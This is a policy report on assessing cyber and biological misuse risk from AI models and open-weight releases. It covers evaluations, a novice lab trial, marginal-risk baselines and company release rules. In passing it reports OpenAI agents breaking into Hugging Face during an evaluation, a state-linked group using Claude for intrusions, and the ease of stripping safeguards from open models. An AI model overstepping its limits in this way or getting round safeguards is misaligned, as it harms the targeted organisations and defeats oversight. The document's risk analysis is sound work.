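The best-documented malicious attack by AI agents used a closed model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented login details. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims, which Z.ai could not have done if the group had been running GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

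The break-in at Hugging Face also involved closed models, but OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation, and nobody had set out to rob the company. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can penetrate a real organisation, but very little evidence of how many criminals will try.

Evidence from ordinary crime is less dramatic than laboratory results, and a useful check on them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the AI-made exploits used in real attacks were still not very good, and that attackers' skill lagged behind their intentions. But this evidence predates GLM-5.3 by two months, and criminals need time to adopt a new tool.

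Public reports also overrepresent attacks that use closed models, because the providers of those models can see what customers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that providers detect and report half of the serious attacks that use closed models, while investigators trace only 5% of those that use open models to the model involved. Five public reports for each kind of model would then imply about 10 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones. An assessor therefore can't take the lack of well-documented attacks with open-weight models as evidence that such attacks are either rare or common.

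### What tests without active defenders cannot show

ExploitBench has no defenders, which matters little because attackers can develop exploits offline. GLM-5.3's 12% success rate is therefore fairly realistic in this respect, and repeated attempts can raise it.

How much extra attempts help an attacker depends on how the successes are distributed across the flaws. Fifty successes in ten attempts at each of 41 flaws could mean that GLM-5.3 exploited five flaws every time and the others never, in which case extra attempts gain the attacker nothing. The successes could also be spread over all 41 flaws, and then extra attempts might eventually produce an exploit for almost every one. An evaluator should therefore report how many different flaws the model exploited as well as its average success rate.

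The absence of a security team from the test matters much more for attacks inside a network, where one detected failure can end the campaign. Without one, an assessor cannot tell how quietly the model works, how well it adapts when defenders respond, or how long it can stay hidden.

The strongest closed models face the same limitation. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. This shows that the model can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it could finish one against a power company's security staff.

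Tests with simulated networks can also underestimate the danger. In a real attack, a skilled person can take over when the model gets stuck and then hand the work back, as Anthropic's researchers could. Irregular's result of three of 13 may therefore be too low for a criminal team attacking a company without alert defenders, although it is too high for an unaided model facing such defenders.

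## Assessing biological misuse

Assessors can't test a biological attack from beginning to end, as they can an attack on a simulated company network, because a realistic test would involve making a weapon. Besides information, an attacker needs materials, a laboratory, hands-on skill and success at a long series of steps, and a model can only advise on most of them. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research organisation RAND, describes getting information out of a model as "one small step" on a long pathway. Assessors therefore test parts of the pathway, mainly what models know and how much they help beginners, and have to infer the overall risk from the results.

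### Why biology needs different evidence

The possible harm is also much larger than in most cyber scenarios. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (Guerra, 2026) discusses events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. COVID-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, so an event ten times as large would kill about 70 million people. If releasing a model raised the yearly chance of such an event by one in a million, the expected toll would rise by 70 deaths a year. No experiment could detect such a small change, and there is no series of past attacks from which to estimate it.

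Guerra separates three ways AI could add to the danger. A model could help someone acquire a known kind of weapon, help them get past the controls on materials, or help them design something that doesn't exist in nature. Most published tests concern the first.

Knowledge tests are the easiest to run, and models now do very well on them. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which experts, most with doctorates, scored 38%. The best models of 2025 beat that by up to 60%, which puts them at about 61%. At troubleshooting laboratory experiments, they did up to 90% better than the experts. (OpenAI's gpt-oss, tested on different questions in the same year, still fell short of experts at finding faults in protocols.)

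AISI also found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This odds ratio is larger than the ratio between the shares of people who succeeded. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, the share in the other group would be 54%, or 2.7 times as large. That is still a large effect on planning, but carrying out a plan takes skills that no written test measures.

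### From ruling danger out to being unable to

In 2024, studies usually concluded that models added nothing to the risk of biological misuse. A RAND study found that the language models then available "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, likewise found that no model at the time, open or closed, offered uplift over what was publicly available.

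In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that existing models already raised the risk of biological weapons. They wanted benchmarks based on the tasks an attacker has to complete, to test whether a model can guide someone through the steps that determine success.

Developers changed their position in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters on biological requests and tighter security around the weights, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse and carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

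By June 2026, Anthropic had judged that its models had reached the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds, which covers known kinds of weapons. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Guerra took a similar view in August, telling Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

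The higher threshold is harder to test because a language model may not do the design work itself. Specialised biological models produce genetic sequences instead of text, and academic groups publish many of them openly. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents can manage the first steps of using these tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. They recommend testing next whether agents can use the tools for design. An assessor who tests a language model without these tools could therefore miss what it can do with a downloaded one.

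### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability has to protect its model as if the model had reached the threshold, even though the developer has not found that capability. It has accepted that safety is what must be proven. The developer of a closed model doesn't have to withhold it, but does have to filter biological requests, monitor accounts and guard the weights.

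The reasoning is sound if the protection is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent:

**A safeguard is worth having if p × L > C**

Here p is the chance that the model is past the threshold, L is the harm the safeguard would prevent if it is, and C is the harm the safeguard does to legitimate users. Suppose L is 100 units. If filters do 2 units of harm by blocking some honest researchers, they are worth having once p exceeds 2%. A developer that wants to publish weights would have to keep them private to get equivalent protection, which might do 20 units of harm through lost research and competition. If L is the same, withholding the weights is worthwhile only when p exceeds 20%. If p is 10%, a developer could consistently filter a closed model and publish the weights of an equally capable one.

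These numbers are invented, and if the possible harm is as large as a pandemic, L could be big enough to justify withholding release even when p is very small. But the example shows why a finding of "cannot rule out" makes it much easier to decide on filters than on release.

The phrase describes the tests as well as the model. Once models beat experts on every knowledge test, assessors can no longer use those tests to rule out risk, even if the models would be little help in a laboratory. Every later model will get the same cautious rating until somebody builds a test that a safe model could pass. Caution is still the right response to uninformative tests, but an assessor shouldn't count each new precautionary rating as fresh evidence of danger.

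According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, developers (in their reports) and risk teams at government institutes now treat major AI-enabled attacks, including biological ones, as a credible possibility.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about beginners in a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that together resemble part of a difficult biological workflow. Half could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the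 companies' safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing three core tasks.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells alive and growing, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |
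| The same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core tasks: rate assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: rate forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

On the main measure, access to models made no detectable difference. Both groups did far worse than expected, which shows that the work is harder for beginners than specialists think, even with a well-equipped laboratory. But with only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't measure the models' effect precisely. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

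The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a language model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, but a modest increase is most likely. An assessor should not multiply the 1.4 across the steps of an attack, because the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing the core sequence, so the advantage did not compound as it would if the steps were independent.

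The group with models also made more partial progress. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. That group also succeeded with the cells about six days sooner. These analyses can detect smaller differences than the main measure, but they are weaker evidence on the most important question, whether models help people make something, because someone can get further and still fail.

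The participants' experience helps explain the gap between knowledge tests and laboratory results. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work but often recommended the wrong materials for the task that depended on analysing genetic sequences, and beginners couldn't spot the errors. Beginners also often don't know what to ask, a difficulty that benchmarks don't measure because experts write the questions. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the group with models had a lower opinion of them at the end than in the second week.

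### What the trial cannot tell about 2026 models

The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in the second half. Anyone can now download GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about equal overall to the later GPT-5.2, so it is probably stronger in general than any model the participants used. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the older models, not to newer ones. No comparable trial with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026.

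It is hard to predict how different the result of a new trial would be. Wrong materials and wrong sequences held participants back, and better models should make fewer of those errors. Hong and colleagues mention specialised systems that already make fewer. People are also getting better at using AI. Manual skill may improve much less, since it is hard to learn a movement, or how to recognise healthy cells, from a written answer. If most beginners fail because they lack practical skill, a much more knowledgeable model could still give them little extra help.

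The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and more restrictive in others. Participants received a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and did each task separately rather than as part of one project. A real attacker would have to manage all of that, so the trial's success rates are too high for a lone beginner. But participants had only four hours' training in using models, worked only in scheduled sessions and could not study at home. A determined attacker would have fewer limits. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

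Beginners may not be the most worrying users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases, and in all of them the users Anthropic banned were working scientists. Anthropic could not say that they intended harm, and it acknowledged that the cases do not show anyone would use the capability to build a weapon. But the cases do show why a study of novices leaves out an important group. People who already have the practical skills can recognise a model's mistakes and need help only with what they don't know.

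### The evidence on open-weight models

In a 2026 study, RAND found that several open-weight models had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. It also found that removing their safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of many capable actors. Guerra gave no figures when she described the study, so it is unclear from her account how close the capabilities are, or how this varies between recalling facts and solving laboratory problems. The finding about safeguards is easier to accept because OpenAI, Anthropic and others have found the same with different models.

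SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biological as well as cyber tasks. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive biology questions. The results probably differ because of the tasks, since dual-use work has legitimate purposes and GLM-5.2 also refused cyber tasks only when the request was openly malicious. SaferAI's result is more relevant to assessing the risk from attackers who hide their purpose.

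Refusals vary widely between models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models from ten developers on questions that a public chatbot should decline. The models' results differed by more than 90 percentage points. SecureBio also included 144 harmless questions that models should answer, because a model that refuses all biology questions would be useless to researchers. For an open model, such a test mainly shows how it would respond to casual users, who run it without modifying it.

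Developers of open models rarely supply better evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes standards for testing models whose weights others can change, and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards checked, and most met none. When a developer has published no alarming results, it is therefore usually because nobody ran the relevant test.

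### From a matching closed model to an unacceptable release

Critics of open release can build a simple argument from this evidence:

1. An open-weight model matches a closed model in biology.
2. The closed model needed strong safeguards to be acceptable.
3. The open model's safeguards will not last once people hold the weights.
4. Therefore its release is unacceptable.

The first premise is fairly strong for the closed models that developers began protecting in mid-2025. GLM-5.2 appeared about a year after them and was only a few months behind the frontier of spring 2026. But equal scores on written questions don't show that two models would be equally helpful in the laboratory, and the published accounts of the RAND and SaferAI tests contain little about practical help. An assessor needs to compare the open and closed models in biology with the refusals removed from both. OpenAI did this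 for gpt-oss and o3, at considerable expense.

The strength of the second premise depends on which closed model the critic has in mind. Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out danger. Novices in the trial used models that included some from the Opus 4 series, with the classifiers off, and the benefit was probably modest. So "needed strong safeguards" overstates the case for that generation of models, at least for novices. The phrase is much fairer for Mythos 5, which Anthropic concluded could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The case for withholding an open model's weights would therefore be far stronger if the model matched Mythos 5 in biology than if it matched Opus 4.

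Few people dispute the third premise for refusals. Data filtering is the main exception, provided the developer can show that it survives further training.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on another assumption, that a risk that justifies filters on a closed service also justifies withholding a model's weights. As the earlier example showed, withholding weights has greater downsides than filtering and may need stronger evidence. It also matters who can run the model and what other obstacles they face.

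The argument does shift the burden of proof to developers. A developer whose model matches a protected closed one has no good reason to publish the weights without a serious biological test, and Paskov and colleagues' review suggests that most developers publish without one. If the closed model has reached a threshold, the developer should be able to explain what will replace the safeguards that releasing the weights removes.

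### Barriers outside the model

The most common reply is that other barriers protect against misuse, whether or not the attacker's model has open weights. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check what customers order and who they are. Laboratories, equipment and training are hard to get.

RAND (2026) proposes nine measures that would work in layers. The second column below applies them to somebody running an open-weight model privately.

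| RAND's measures | Effect on a private user of an open model | Where they help most |
|---|---|---|
| Three that restrict dangerous information and AI tools | Little, unless the model or tool is still unpublished | Lone individuals |
| One that expands screening of products and customers | Unchanged | Lone individuals |
| Three that deter attacks: early warning, attribution and rapid response | Unchanged | Well-funded groups and states |
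| Two that detect misuse: monitoring of model use and shared warning signs | Monitoring fails; signs from suppliers and others remain | Determined actors who get around the other barriers |

The reply is therefore partly right. Screening and deterrence remain in place after a model's weights are released, and if screening stopped every attempt, the model would add little risk. RAND also expects model safeguards alone to do little against a sophisticated state.

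Real barriers are imperfect, so they reduce the risk without cancelling the increase that a model causes. Suppose an attacker has to work out a plan, get the materials and do the laboratory work, and the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones, are 20%, 5% and 5%. The overall chance is 0.05%. If a model raises the first figure to 60%, the overall chance rises to 0.15%. The last two steps keep the overall chance low in both cases, but it triples however difficult those steps are. Screening would have to stop two-thirds of the people who now get through it to bring the risk back to where it was.

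A model might also weaken the barriers themselves, which is the second of Guerra's three dangers. If it raised the attacker's chance of getting the materials from 5% to 10%, the overall chance would rise to 0.3%, six times the original figure. An assessor who treats screening as independent of the model would miss this effect.

The Belfer Center concludes that physical obstacles still matter but are weakening because of insiders, compromised supply chains, suppliers that do not screen, and open models outside companies' safety systems. On this view, anyone who cites screening to defend releasing an open model is relying on a safeguard that the release may help to weaken.

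RAND cautions that some of its nine measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone, but people everywhere can download the weights on the day they are released. A developer can reasonably count as a safeguard the screening that suppliers already do in the places where an attacker could order. It should not count screening that governments have only proposed, because it cannot take the model back if that screening is never introduced.

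## Choosing what to compare a release with

In the invented example of a biological attack, a model raised the attacker's chance of success from 0.05% to 0.15%. That comparison assumed the attacker would otherwise have no model. If the attacker could already download an equally helpful one, publishing another would leave the chance at 0.15%.

Marginal risk is the increase over a chosen baseline, and absolute risk is the whole 0.15%. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, explains that companies increasingly focus on marginal risk, which is generally easier to measure. A trial like the one with 153 novices can measure the difference a model makes, but calculating absolute risk also requires an estimate of how many people will try.

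### Six steps for judging added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to judge the marginal risk of open-weight models. They applied it to two kinds of misuse. One is the making of sexual images of real people without their consent:

1. The assessor specifies the threat and who is behind it. Here, individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
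2. The assessor describes the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and had used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to make more than 100,000 of them.
3. The assessor lists existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals across platforms.
4. The assessor looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. People can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the tuned version, others need little skill to use it. Several real cases had already caused harm.
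5. The assessor asks how easily society could defend against the addition. Some of these models run on a phone, so keeping them out of people's hands is not feasible, but action against specially tuned versions and against distribution is.
6. The assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. Better safeguards in future models would not affect the ones already released, and the images can spread through anonymous or encrypted services.

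Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They concluded that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones.

The second verdict depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, which can build working exploits as well as find flaws, so both assumptions need checking again. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated them in the sixth step, a reader in 2026 can see which parts of the 2024 verdict are most likely to be out of date.

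Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to review seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. All seven identified a threat, but only one completed every step. Four offered no evidence that open models added to the risk, and four left out their uncertainties and assumptions. A study of biological risk, for example, showed that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. It just doesn't establish whether open models add risk.

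The method is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It does not compare the added risk with the benefits, account for the downsides of withholding the model, or cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of yet.

### How NTIA used the idea

In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, built its advice to the president around marginal risk. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drew on 332 public comments. Commenters generally supported the approach, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and GitHub. Several of these organisations publish or host open models and had an interest in a test that favours them, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also thought the comparison important.

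NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are open than when they are closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside NTIA's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future releases and goes beyond what already published weights make possible.

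This test is demanding because a risk has to exceed three baselines at once. NTIA wanted to avoid restricting open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The third condition is also there because no restriction can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. That warning is sensible but hard to reconcile with the third condition. If an equally dangerous open model is already available, a second one has no marginal risk by NTIA's definition, so any reason to withhold it must come from another standard.

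The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how long open models take to match closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if the risks grew. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that even with perfect forecasts of what models can do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The agency also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model with the dangerous capability was released, which would be too late for open weights.

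### One release against four baselines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal gang has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain company using the internet and ordinary hacking tools. The best open-weight model already published would raise the chance to 12%, and the best closed model, without safeguards, would raise it to 30%. A developer wants to publish a new open-weight model that would raise the chance to 25%, but its rule is to publish only if the release adds no more than 10 percentage points.

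The gang can also try to jailbreak the closed model. If it gets past the safeguards and avoids a ban 40% of the time, and otherwise uses the best open model, its overall chance of success is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 12%, or 19.2%.

| Baseline | Gang's chance without the release | Added by the release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet and ordinary tools | 5% | 20 points | Withhold |
| Best open model | 12% | 13 points | Withhold |
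| Best closed model, jailbroken when possible | 19.2% | 5.8 points | Publish |
| Best closed model, judged by ability alone | 30% | Nothing | Publish |

The model and the limit are the same in every row, so a developer that is allowed to choose its baseline can get whichever verdict it prefers.

To find out what publishing would change, the assessor should compare the release with what the attacker could get without it, which is the jailbroken baseline. That baseline depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. If the gang got past them less than one time in six, the release would add more than 10 points and the verdict would change to "withhold". Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that assessors should examine a closed model's safeguards and not assume that a closed release is safe.

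The bottom row is a poor baseline for misuse because it assumes that the closed model's safeguards do nothing, but it is more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard evaluation for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. This focuses testing where surprises are most likely. However, a model well below the closed frontier can still be far more capable than anything criminals can now use, so a low rank alone should not decide whether to release it.

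GLM-5.3 was nearly such a case. In Anthropic's exploit tests, it was far more capable than other open-weight models but no more capable than Mythos Preview. But for a criminal who could neither get approval to use Mythos Preview nor trick a comparable public model into helping, almost everything GLM-5.3 could do was a new capability.

The right baseline also varies by actor, since a state team usually has better alternatives to the released model than a novice does. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a closed model and, in biology, with rival open models. Assessors should likewise use more than one baseline for each kind of actor.

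### How small additions become a large one

Even a well-chosen baseline can mislead if it moves with every release. Suppose that each new open-weight model raises the total risk by 10% over the level its predecessor left, and that a regulator allows any release that adds less than 15%:

**Total risk after n releases = starting risk × 1.1ⁿ**

After four releases the risk is 1.46 times the starting level, and after eight it is 2.1 times, yet all eight would pass. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out between April and August 2026, and at that pace eight releases would take less than a year.

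A percentage limit also allows larger increases as the total grows. The first release may add up to 15% of the starting risk, but the ninth may add 15% of a total that has more than doubled, or about 32% of the starting risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends expressing increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

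The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as one approach to open-weight models, but warns that small increases in risk can compound into a large increase even when each release looks acceptable. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his colleagues compared this to a frog that does not notice the water heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* says there is some value in comparing a new model with other available ones, but rejects any rule that judges a developer's open-weight release against that developer's previous release, warning that such baselines could lead to exponential growth in risk.

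Developers can also use one another's releases as the baseline. If one company publishes a model that adds 10% to the risk, its rival can cite that model and publish one that is 10% riskier still. The first company can then do the same, and neither ever exceeds the limit. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The less cautious company then sets the baseline for everyone. Some companies' safety policies already let them weaken their safeguards after a rival's release.

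Outsiders often cannot tell which baseline a company has used. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from those that include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which kind they use. As a result, two companies can both report a "small" marginal risk and mean very different things.

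The steady 10% is only an illustration, and most real releases probably add much less. An attacker who wants the most capable open model will ignore a weaker one, so a release adds risk mainly when it is better or cheaper than everything else available for some harmful task. Defences can also improve between releases and reduce the total. But some releases will add much more than 10%, as GLM-5.3 did for exploits. The objection holds even if the rate varies, because judging each release only by the risk it adds puts no limit on the total.

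### When refusing a release prevents nothing

Defenders of marginal risk reasonably reply that if an equally capable model is already available for download, attackers will use that one. Withholding the new model then prevents no attacks, however high the total risk already is, and it harms the researchers, small companies and hospitals that could have used it.

This reply works for a release that adds nothing, but it is much weaker for one that adds 10%, because a refusal would prevent that 10%.

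Critics find the idea of marginal risk evasive. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes AI developers for asking only how much worse one more dangerous system makes things when others are already building them. It compares the developers to a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic.

The laboratory analogy fits accidents better than misuse. If two laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of causing a pandemic in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. The second laboratory nearly doubles the risk, and a marginal analysis would attribute almost the full 1% to it. A second open-weight model as capable as the first does not double the number of attacks in the same way, because an attacker needs only one model.

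However, the marginal measure gives strange results when everyone's risk is high, because a developer's contribution looks smaller the riskier its rivals are. The discussion below the post gives the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% without any one of them. Each developer therefore adds only 3.2 percentage points, although its own risk is 80%.

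A developer may also argue that somebody else will soon publish an equivalent model. The release then brings the harm forward instead of creating it permanently:

**Added harm = extra harm per year × years until an equivalent release**

In the invented example from the first section, publishing a strong model added $5.8 million in expected harm a year. If a rival would publish an equally capable model three months later, the release adds only three months of that harm, or about $1.5 million. This calculation is fair if the rival's plans are certain. But the rival can make the same calculation about the first developer, and then both publish because each expects the other to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that counting competitors' expected models could make every company reckless in this way. An assessor should therefore reduce the harm estimate only a little for a rival release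 that nobody has announced.

### Four ways to limit the total

The table applies four remedies to the eight releases that each add 10%. The limits are invented, and a regulator could make any of them stricter or looser.

| Remedy | Example of a rule | Releases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline date | No release may take the risk more than 15% above its level on that date | One |
| Cumulative budget | All releases in a year may together add 50% | Four |
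| Absolute ceiling | Total expected harm must stay below twice the starting level | Seven |
| Periodic review | Assessors recalculate the total after every fourth release | Four before anyone checks |

The simplest way to keep the baseline from moving is to fix its date. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to build such a baseline by using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate every part of a threat scenario without language models, before adding the effect of AI. A fixed baseline gets harder to maintain as it ages, because after several years few attackers will be working without AI and old crime records will describe software and defences that no longer exist. It can also lead to blocking a release that adds nothing to what attackers already have, even though blocking achieves least in that case.

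An absolute ceiling limits total harm, which matters most, and accounts for improvements in society's defences. It has the most support among researchers. Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote that companies or regulators need a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they can use marginal analysis safely. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes categories of expected harm that commit a developer to particular protections in advance. This would bring AI closer to established risk management, which sets the criteria for acceptable risk before the analysis begins, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026).

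Both the ceiling and the risk below it are hard to quantify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it examined less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify. If the estimate of total risk could be wrong by a factor of ten, a ceiling at twice today's level means little in practice. A ceiling also puts the whole burden on whichever developer arrives after others have used up the allowed risk.

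A cumulative budget would make that problem explicit by setting in advance how much risk each developer may add. *CENTRY* (2026) sets such limits for the components of a single AI system. Doing the same for successive releases would be much harder. A single system usually has one owner, who can accept more risk from one part in exchange for less from another, while open-weight models come from competing companies in several countries. Somebody would have to divide the budget among them, and a first-come, first-served rule would reward companies for rushing. *CENTRY* also stresses that a model's risk changes with its data, computing resources and conditions of use. An open-weight model could therefore use up more of the budget long after its release, for instance if somebody finds a better way to run it.

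Periodic review is the remedy that takes the least work and needs the least agreement. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on compounding and ask developers to check regularly whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release. NTIA's plan to monitor risks and keep restrictions in reserve is a government version of this. But a review can only affect the next release, and it achieves nothing if nobody has to act on it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that government bodies recognise restrictions on open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them.

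Until regulators agree on a ceiling, an assessor can report two figures for each kind of actor: what the release adds to the tools that actor can already get, and how far the risk has risen since a fixed date. For the fourth release in the example, the figures would be 10% and 46%. If the first figure is close to zero and the second is high, withholding the model will achieve little, and the money is better spent on defences such as faster software updates. If both are high, the case for withholding it is strong. The assessor should name the models in the baseline and the date of the comparison, so that whoever assesses the next release can add to the running total.

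## Revising thresholds and release rules

AI companies write most of their own release rules and can change them at any time. Several did so in 2025 and 2026 because a rival had caught up, their own models had become more capable, or their safeguards had failed. A company may loosen a rule because it has better evidence or just because of commercial pressure, and readers can rarely tell which from the new text alone.

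### How competitors and incidents change company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced the second version in April 2025, it described a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

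An open-weight release such as GLM-5.3 could plausibly trigger this clause, and the last condition would then be easy to meet. Someone who runs an open model privately faces no filters, so almost any filter on a closed service is more protective. That leaves the condition about overall risk as the main constraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to misuse a model. Thirty can run the rival's open model, and the other 70 depend on OpenAI's service, whose safeguards let 10% of them through. Loosening the safeguards to let 50% through would help 28 more people, even though the rival's model was already public.

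Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic has also argued for slower frontier development, and the two positions are compatible if it thinks a pause works only when rivals pause too. But the change removes the protection when competition is closest, which is when a developer has the strongest incentive to rush.

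OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026 after problems with its own models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) bases the need for stronger safeguards on the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the "Critical" cyber threshold.

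According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. The company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also thought frontier training should run without live internet access, and it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards. These rules assume that OpenAI keeps the weights. Sandboxes and monitoring would not protect anyone from a downloaded copy, so the company could not treat publishing weights as another stage of deployment.

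OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that covers the company's legal duties in the EU and California. It explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. An assessor therefore has to check both documents, because a company can loosen a voluntary promise without changing what the law requires of it.

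### Meta's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

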